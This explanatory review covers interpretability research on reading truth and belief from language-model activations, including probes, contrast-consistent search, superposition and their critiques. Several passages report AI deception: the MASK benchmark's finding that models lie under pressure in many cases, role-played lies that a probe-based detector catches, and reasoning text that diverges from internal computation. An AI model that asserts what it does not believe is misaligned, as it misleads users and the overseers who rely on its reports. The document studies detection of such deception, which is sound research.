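# Reading truth and evidence inside neural networks, and how completely a network can be understood

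## What it means to read truth and evidence inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, trains first on text. It predicts the next word of a passage, and the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Developers do not enter facts or rules of inference by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A model may complete "The capital of France is" correctly every time, yet its developers cannot look up where it stores that fact, how much confidence the model assigns to it, or what evidence the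 answer is based on.

Interpretability researchers try to recover such things from the finished network, and they have plenty of data to work with. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau says that a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can record billions of signals from an artificial network in minutes. He reduces much of the field to the questions of what information a network contains and what information it uses. A method can show that a network contains some information without showing whether the network uses it.

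Asking a model is easier than looking inside it, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Bau thinks this text is worth reading. But it is also an output of the network, and studies have found that it does not always match the computation behind the answer, so researchers want to look inside.

### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small ordinary network processes each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

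Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The list of numbers at the word "in" starts as an encoding of that word alone, so by the final layer the network must have moved everything relevant about the city into it.

Each layer takes the current list as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original encoding plus everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way for layers to exchange information. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of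 thousands in a large one.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token, or piece of input. A sentence has many tokens, so researchers have to choose which one to look at. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose by experiment. They ran Meta's model LLaMA-2-13B on a false statement, replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from a matching true statement, and checked whether the model's true-or-false answer changed. The positions that mattered were the place name, the statement's last word, its closing full stop, and the point where the model gives its answer. From these, they chose to take their readings at the last word and full stop.

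### A probe worked by hand

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as truth, from a network's activations, without the text as input. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

Suppose that activations had only three numbers, and that four statements gave these (the values are invented):

| Statement | Label | Activation |
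|---|---|---|
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | (2, 0, 1) |
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | true | (4, 2, 1) |
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | false | (0, 2, 2) |
| The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | false | (2, 0, 2) |

The simplest recipe is the one that Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing. The true statements average (3, 1, 1) and the false ones (1, 1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0, −1). This is a direction, a fixed vector in the space of activations, and the probe treats the distance of an activation along it as a measure of truth. Before scoring anything, one subtracts the average of all four statements, (2, 1, 1.5), so that only differences between statements count:

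score = 2 × (first − 2) + 0 × (second − 1) − 1 × (third − 1.5)

The four statements score 0.5, 4.5, −4.5 and −0.5, in the order of the table. A new statement, "The city of Lyon is in France", has activation (3, 4, 2). Its score is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is above zero, so the probe classifies it as true. The middle number, 4, is higher than anything in the training data, but it has no effect because the true and false statements have the same average in that position.

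The logistic function, a standard formula for converting any score to a number between 0 and 1, turns 1.5 into 0.82. That number depends on the scale of the activations, so it does not show that the model is 82 per cent sure about Lyon. If every activation were twice as large and we fitted the probe again, the score would be 6 and the output above 0.99, though the statement had not changed. We would need separate evidence to connect the probe's output with the model's own confidence.

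*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines a truth direction as the perpendicular to a plane that separates the activations of true statements from those of false ones. Points on the plane score exactly zero. Different methods can find different planes, and therefore different directions, even when they sort the same statements equally well. A support vector machine, for instance, finds the plane with the widest margin on both sides.

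The usual measure of how well a probe separates true statements from false ones is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The toy data contain four pairs of one true and one false statement, and the true statement scores higher in all four, so the AUROC is 1. If the Hanoi statement had scored 1 instead of −0.5, it would have outscored the Tokyo statement, and the AUROC would have dropped to 0.75.

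Even a probe with a perfect AUROC shows only what the network contains, which is Bau's question. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Researchers commonly test for that connection by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. In the toy example, adding (2, 0, −1) to the average false activation gives exactly the average true one. Marks and Tegmark scaled their vectors on this principle, added them to the activations of false statements, and measured how far the model moved towards labelling those statements true. It moved a long way in many of their tests, but it also moved when they used a direction derived from likely and unlikely text with no facts in it, in some tests by more than half the full distance. Steering can therefore show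 that a direction affects the output, but what the direction represents remains a matter of interpretation.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Truth would be only one of the properties of the input that a network represents. Researchers call these properties features. One feature might be that a noun is plural, and another that the text refers to a particular famous person. The network usually represents each feature as a direction. If all these directions were at right angles to one another, each could be read without interference from the rest, but a space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand such directions.

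Networks appear to get round this limit by using slightly overlapping directions, which lets them store more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data. The paper also analyses the simple case of three features in two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart.

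The three directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Each has length 1, and the inner product of any two is −0.5, which is how much a reading along one direction picks up from the other. If an input contains only feature A, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings along A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. B and C are absent, so their readings should be zero, and the −0.5 in each is a false signal caused by A.

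Networks can filter out some of this. A common component, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. But the readings are wrong when features occur together. With A and B both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5, half what it should be. With all three present, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), as if the input contained none of them. Superposition therefore works well only for features that seldom appear together.

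Real networks have far more dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so any two features can overlap much less than in the triangle. Some overlap can remain, so a reading along a truth direction may include small contributions from features unrelated to truth. To separate these contributions, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

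Features describe what a network represents at some point, and circuits describe how it gets from there to an answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines a circuit as a part of the network made up of features and the weights connecting them, though many studies use larger components, such as whole attention units, in place of features. Some circuits are simple. In the one-layer models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied, an attention unit looks back from the current token to an earlier one and changes the odds of particular next tokens accordingly. Others work in ways a programmer would not have guessed. A small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, used Fourier transforms, a technique from the mathematics of waves, instead of carrying digits as a person would.

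### Truth, belief, assertion and justification

The toy probe learned from statements labeled "true" or "false". It may have found something other than truth, because four properties coincide in such data. A statement can be true, the model can believe it, the model can assert it, and evidence can justify the belief. The model believes a statement if it treats the statement as true and uses it that way, whatever it outputs.

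The American poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. Suppose a model's training text contained one careful statistical report, which misprinted the rate as 12.4, and thousands of forum posts that gave it as 15. Because 15 was repeated so often, the model answers 15 when asked neutrally and uses 15 in its calculations. When a user asks for a press release on behalf of an official who wants to boast, the model writes that the rate was 4 per cent. In this case the truth is 11.4, the best evidence in the training text supports 12.4, the model believes 15, and it asserts 4.

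The statistics give the first figure, and the press release shows what the model asserts. The model's belief and the basis for it are harder to find. To find the basis, one would have to establish that the figure of 15 came from the forum posts, and then judge that the posts were poor support for it. The model's own explanation may not help. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and gives respectable reasons for its recommendations, while its internal computation depends on race or gender.

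It is easy to get a model to assert something it does not believe. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 widely used models on about 1,500 cases. In each case they first put the model in a situation that rewarded a falsehood, such as writing publicity for a client, and then asked it about the same fact neutrally, several times. They counted a lie when the statement under pressure contradicted a belief that the neutral answers consistently showed. Among the ten leading models of the time whose lying rates they list, the rate ran from 27 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for xAI's Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The method treats a model's neutral answers as its beliefs, so a model that misreported its beliefs in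 those answers too would pass as honest, a limit that bears directly on the case for reading internals.

Simple training data don't separate these properties. "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is true, and a capable model presumably believes it, would assert it, and has seen ample evidence for it. A probe trained on thousands of such sentences could have learned to detect any of the four, or something closely related. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own probes cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

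### Two questions and four views

One question is whether developers can read what a model holds true, how firmly, and on what evidence. Another is whether they can understand a network completely, so that they can explain everything it computes. The answers are partly independent, because developers might need only a small part of the network to read its beliefs reliably, just as a doctor can take a patient's temperature without understanding the whole body.

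The second question also depends on what counts as understanding. Bereska and Gavves describe mechanistic interpretability as aiming to specify a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Sharkey and colleagues want to understand the mechanisms well enough to predict the network's behaviour or achieve other practical goals. An explanation could meet that practical standard and still leave much of the network unexplained.

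Researchers have taken four broad positions on these questions. Some hold that large models represent the truth of factual statements along a direction in activation space, and that a simple probe can find it. Critics reply that such a probe does not yet read belief, because a state has to meet further standards to count as a belief, including that the model uses it. Others make the more ambitious claim that a network can be explained completely, with every part of its computation translated into terms that people can follow. A fourth group expects understanding to stay partial but thinks it can still be good enough to predict, monitor and correct what models do.

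## The view that truth is a readable direction

According to this view, a language model processing a factual statement computes whether the statement is true and records the result along a direction in the residual stream, where a simple probe can read it. The idea developed in papers from 2022 to 2024 in response to a worry about training. A model trained to imitate human text also learns to imitate human mistakes, and one trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. But information about what is true is useful for many tasks, so a model may represent the truth internally even when its output is false, and developers could then read it from the activations.

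### Finding the direction without labels

Most probes need labelled examples, and people can only label statements that they can check themselves. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that either a clear-cut statement or its negation is true, but not both. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a sentence are likely to behave this way.

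The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", run the model on both versions and record the activation at the last token. The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the difference caused by the answer word, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.

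A probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, using a direction and the logistic function. Call the result p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the direction to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller number, 0.2² = 0.04. The total loss is 0.05.

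The consistency loss alone would allow a useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything. This probe has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, so its total loss is 0.25, five times as high as before. The confidence loss alone would allow a useless probe that gives 0 to everything, which has a consistency loss of 1. To bring both losses close to zero, a probe has to put one version near 1 and the other near 0.

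For a new question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first example this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". However, a probe that gave 1 to every false version and 0 to every true one would also have a loss of zero, so the losses cannot be used to tell which end of the direction stands for truth. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test data and reported the better score. They also sketch a way to identify the true end without labels.

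"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. One model had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so the averages exclude it. Over the other five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each of the two possible answers came up half the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent, so CCS missed much of the available information.

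A gain of four points is modest, and the case for the view depends more on signs that the probe detects something other than the output. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8. They add that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's behaviour, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false content, may have caused the drop. The direction also carried over between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews, with the answers "positive" and "negative", averaged 71.8 per cent on other datasets. An even simpler method, which takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, reached 70.1 per cent. This suggests that something related to truth is prominent in the activations and easy to find.

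CCS has been less successful as a practical tool. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) trained it from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets and found that it did not reliably reach a good solution on all of them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared it with a newer method that also uses no labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, CCS scored 63 per cent and the newer method 90.9; on school mathematics problems the scores were 67 and 77. Critics have also proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the CCS loss equally well. Stronger evidence for a truth direction comes from probes that use labels.

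### The difference between two averages

Mass-mean probing, the method in the worked example about Tokyo and Hanoi, is the simplest of these. If μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, the direction and the probe are

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

where σ is the logistic function and θ · x is the inner product of the direction with the activation. Marks and Tegmark preferred this to logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, because the best direction for sorting statements can differ from the direction along which the network represents truth.

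In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. Truth moves the activation by (1, 0) and falsehood moves it by (−1, 0). A second feature, unrelated to truth, moves it by (2, 2) when present and (−2, −2) when absent.

| Statement | Second feature | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | present | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| true | absent | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
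| false | present | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| false | absent | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so mass-mean probing gives (2, 0), which is exactly the direction of truth. But it misclassifies two of the four statements because the second feature interferes. Logistic regression on these data tends towards (1, −1), which cancels the second feature and classifies all four correctly, although the network does not represent truth along that line. Marks and Tegmark therefore correct mass-mean probing when classifying new statements of the same kind as the training data. They multiply the activation by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which tilts the boundary much as logistic regression does. For steering, they use the uncorrected difference between the averages.

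They built each dataset from a template on one topic, such as the countries of cities, the meanings of Spanish words or which of two numbers is larger, and chose only claims that the models were very likely to know. They also wanted to rule out the possibility that a probe merely detects likely text. In sentences with "not", the likely text can be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country. Across the negated sentences about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the model's probability for the text was −0.89. Probes that they trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated sentences, so the models must represent something relevant to truth beyond plausibility.

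The best evidence that the probes detect something general is that they transfer between topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words, although the two kinds of statement share almost no vocabulary or structure. In the 13-billion version, the direction that separated true from false statements was reversed between statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller. In the 70-billion version, the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models develop more abstract representations, and that truth may be one of them.

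In their steering experiment, they gave the model two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They steered true statements towards "FALSE" and false ones towards "TRUE", and measured each shift as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and steering raises the average for false ones to 0.56. That is a rise of 1.36 out of a gap of 1.6, which gives a score of 0.85. A score of 1 means that the model labels steered false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

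The scores below are for directions that they derived from statements about cities and their negations.

| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the mass-mean direction had a much larger effect on the output. This would be expected if the mass-mean direction lies closer to the one the network uses. However, Marks and Tegmark could not explain why the direction from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 in the smaller model's false-to-true test.

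Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, looked for effects within the model's reasoning, before it outputs a label. They gave models a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". They then moved the premise's activations along the truth direction and checked whether the hypothesis's activations moved along it too. Their results suggest that models rely partly on this direction when they use the premise to judge the hypothesis, although irrelevant premises often changed the hypothesis's reading as well.

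### A second direction for negation

Critics showed that early probes trained on affirmative statements could fail on statements containing the word "not". Such a probe had evidently learned something that correlated with truth only in its training data. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements to the training data largely fixed the problem, but they left open whether the retrained probe had found one general direction or combined several narrow ones.

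Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only when the statement is affirmative, and with a negated statement it points the opposite way. They approximate each activation as

activation ≈ topic average + τ t_G + τ p t_P

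where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They find both directions by least squares, that is, by choosing the vectors that make the squared error of this approximation as small as possible.

To see how the failure comes about, let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2), and subtract the topic average:

| Statement | τ | p | Activation |
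|---|---|---|---|
| affirmative, true | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) |
| affirmative, false | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) |
| negated, true | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) |
| negated, false | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) |

A mass-mean probe trained only on the affirmative statements has the direction (2, 4), which mixes t_G and t_P. It gives the true negated statement a score of 2 − 8 = −6 and the false one a score of 6, so it misclassifies both. If t_P were as short as t_G, both scores would be zero and the probe could not distinguish the two statements. When the training data include all four kinds of statement, the second coordinates cancel in the averages and the probe's direction is (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

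Real models show a similar pattern. In LLaMA-3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. The polarity-sensitive direction scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in versions of Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2. The general direction also worked for German translations and for statements joined by "and" or "or", neither of which had been in its training data. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, repeated the polarity test in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction trained only on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

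Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on this basis. It measures each activation along the general direction and along a second direction that shows whether the statement is negated, then fits a small classifier to the two numbers. On topics outside its training data it was right 93.9 per cent of the time, about the same as logistic regression at 94.6. It did better than the other methods at detecting lies in role play. The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B act out 26 scenarios, each with and without a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent has to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about pests. One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand. On the 104 that were clearly true or clearly lies, the detector was right 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 for mass-mean probing, 79 for logistic regression and 73 for CCS.

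None of the probes had been trained on anything like these conversations, so this is perhaps the most impressive result in favour of the view. But half the replies were too ambiguous to count or fitted neither category. The termite prompt also explicitly mentions the infestation, so the model didn't have to recall or infer it. Lies about facts that a model learned in training or inferred could be harder to detect.

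### Why training might produce a truth direction

A language model learns by predicting text, much of which is false, so it isn't obvious why it would keep track of truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) base their explanation on the assumption that true statements tend to occur near other true statements in the data, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

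They looked for this clustering in news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certainly true, certainly false or something in between. Of the events marked certainly true or certainly false, about 2.1 per cent were false. If the false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044 per cent of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09 per cent. This supports the assumption only indirectly, because the annotators labelled events by how the text presented them. For example, an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would add to the count of false events.

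Ravfogel and colleagues studied the mechanism by training very small transformers on artificial sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise. A model that has learned the facts but doesn't use the truth of the first pair must divide its probability for the last item between the correct attribute and the others. Using the truth of the first pair lowers the model's average loss by the binary entropy of ρ when there are many possible attributes. This reduction is one bit when half of the sequences are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

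In the simplest version, the attention layer adds the contributions of the first subject and its attribute. After training, the subject "France" adds the vector for its expected answer, "Paris", and subtracts the vector for "France". The attribute "Paris" adds the vector for its matching subject, "France", and subtracts the vector for "Paris". The contributions therefore cancel for a true pair. For the false pair "France, Rome", the sum is Paris − France + Italy − Rome, which has length 2 if the four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

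At this point true pairs differ from false ones in the length of a vector, which a linear probe cannot read. But transformers contain a normalisation step, which rescales each activation to a standard length. Suppose every activation has a constant component of length 1. For a true pair, this component is the whole activation, so its length is still 1 after rescaling. For a false pair, the total length is √5, or about 2.24, so rescaling shrinks the constant component to 0.45. The constant component is now larger for true pairs, so a linear probe can read truth along that fixed direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, a linear probe can separate true from false pairs at the first attribute with the normalisation step but not without it. The rescaling also strengthens the model's prediction after a true pair and flattens it after a false one, which is how the truth signal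 reduces the loss.

A one-layer transformer trained on 99 per cent true sequences learned in two stages. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that stage it gave the memorised answer even in false sequences. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model's confidence in the memorised answer after a false pair fell. A higher proportion of true sequences delayed the signal, but it still appeared at 99.9 per cent and failed to appear only at 100 per cent. Slightly larger transformers trained on short English sentences went through the same stages, though each learned only one type of fact.

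The theory predicts that false statements early in a text will make a large model less likely to give a correct answer later. In LLaMA-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a factual statement cut the probability of the right answer to less than a quarter of what it was after two true ones. Steering along the truth direction tended to undo some of the damage, as the theory also predicts. The two stages should also be visible in training, but the results fit this prediction less well. Ravfogel and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved throughout its training. After 1,000 steps, the model could complete almost none of the test facts, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true did no better than guessing. By step 10,000, the model completed 55 per cent of the facts and the probe's AUROC was 0.67; by the end, the figures were 88 per cent and 0.83. The two rose together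 for much of the training, with no abrupt second stage, and normalisation did not seem to create the signal. Results from large models therefore give some support to the theory's account of why a truth direction is useful, but its account of how the network computes that direction may apply only to small models.

In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows its subject. If large models learn in the same way, a truth direction marks agreement with most of the training text rather than truth itself. In the earlier example of the poverty rate, it would mark the forums' figure of 15 per cent as true.

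### What holders of the view claim and concede now

The view still has supporters. *Correctness Is a Direction* (October 2026) treats the linear encoding of properties like truth as established, and credits Marks and Tegmark with showing it for truth across model families. Marks and Tegmark tested only LLaMA-2, however, and the evidence across families comes from Bürger and colleagues. Other work has complicated the claim. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones for particular domains, and reports that probes fail on some kinds of lying. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) adds that the direction depends on the layer, the task and the instructions. Bürger and colleagues had already conceded that their analysis showed only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. They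 could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both of their directions, which suggests that other features track truth within a single topic.

Supporters also concede that a direction can only contain what the model has worked out. Burns and colleagues say the model must be able to judge the statement and must actually do so while reading it. Vicidomini's results illustrate the first condition. A single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce, but only 0.792 on a harder dataset, where the model could complete about a third of the facts sampled.

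It is also unclear how well models distinguish what is true from what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples in which true claims sounded true and false claims sounded false, like the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on claims that did not fit this pattern, such as the surprising fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Performance did not improve steadily over training, and models switched back and forth between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. This test used the models' outputs, not a probe, but it suggests that a probe's result could depend on when in training it is applied.

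The best results come from a narrow range of statements. Marks and Tegmark deliberately left out ambiguous or controversial statements, and their definition of true and false excludes answers to questions and expressions of opinion. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion and list larger models among the cases still to be tested.

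## The view that a truth probe does not yet read belief

People who hold this second view accept that probes can separate true statements from false ones. They object that a probe could do this by picking up something other than the model's beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to a person who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are always right and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own predictions. Training likewise rewards a probe for matching the labels, so its output can be accurate without matching anything the model treats as true. They consider whether models have beliefs at all to be a largely empirical question that remains open.

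### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks as probes on labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. The method tests each probe on a topic left out of its training data. With Meta's LLaMA-30B, the rebuilt probes did fairly well on this test. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

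| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

For the right-hand column, they added the original facts, which include the positive version of every test statement, and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. The probes still did little better than guessing.

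Scores below 50 per cent mean that the probes tended to get negated statements backwards, which fits the polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues later found. Since their general direction handles negation well, this failure is now only weak evidence against truth probes as a class. But these probes had passed the usual test of generality, on unseen topics, and still failed when a single word negated a statement.

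Better training data can fix a particular failure like this one, but Levinstein and Herrmann also object that researchers have to leave out statements such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices", because nobody can label them with confidence. The true statements that remain are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and present in textbooks, so a probe that detects any of these properties will score well. Including negated sentences rules out the possibility that the probe detects "true and contains no negation". Including common misconceptions could help rule out "commonly believed", but neither addition would rule out "accepted by the scientific community".

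Labelling errors can favour a probe that tracks something other than truth. One of Azaria and Mitchell's datasets included the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If its label is "true", a probe for common belief would match that label better than a probe for truth. A probe with only two outputs must also classify every statement as true or false, whatever the model has learned about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes.

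### Why consistency does not single out knowledge

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels, so it avoids these limits on the data. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, where 50 is the lowest possible score. The probe had learned which sentence contained "not", and at the last layer its average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones.

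CCS subtracts averages, which is meant to prevent this. The subtraction works better for linear probes than for the small networks behind these figures, which can also exploit differences other than the average. Levinstein and Herrmann tried several other set-ups, though, and none did better than 57 per cent.

Burns and colleagues had based CCS on the claim that few features of a sentence are as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot tell truth from any other yes-or-no property of the question. Let h be a rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe that gives h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version. The two parts of the loss are

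consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because one of the two numbers is always 0. "Are dogs birds?" has twelve letters, so the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", which wrongly classifies dogs as birds. The probe achieves a perfect loss even though its answers depend only on the number of letters.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second result. They take any probe, choose some of the questions, and replace each output p for those questions with 1 − p. If the probe gave 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", it now gives 0.1 and 0.8. The answer changes from "Yes" to "No", but the sum of the two outputs still differs from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss is still 0.01. The confidence loss also stays the same under their corrected formula, which treats outputs near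 1 like outputs near 0. By choosing which questions to reverse, one can produce any set of answers at the same loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could compute the number of letters from real activations, or that training would find that probe. The probe that training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features unrelated to the right answer.

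In one experiment, researchers gave DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla positive and negative film reviews. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and attributed to her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. CCS and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. A probe trained with labels could still find the right answer in the activations, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. In a version of Google's T5 that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

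Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have detected an opinion. The prompt contained "positive" or "negative" once as Alice's view and once as the proposed answer, so a probe could have detected only whether the two words matched. Another experiment avoids this problem. Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism, and the model had to infer how she would answer the next question. Almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice's wrong answers on companies while doing well on other topics, and these probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic, and Alice's wrong answers did not have this effect with the instruction-tuned model.

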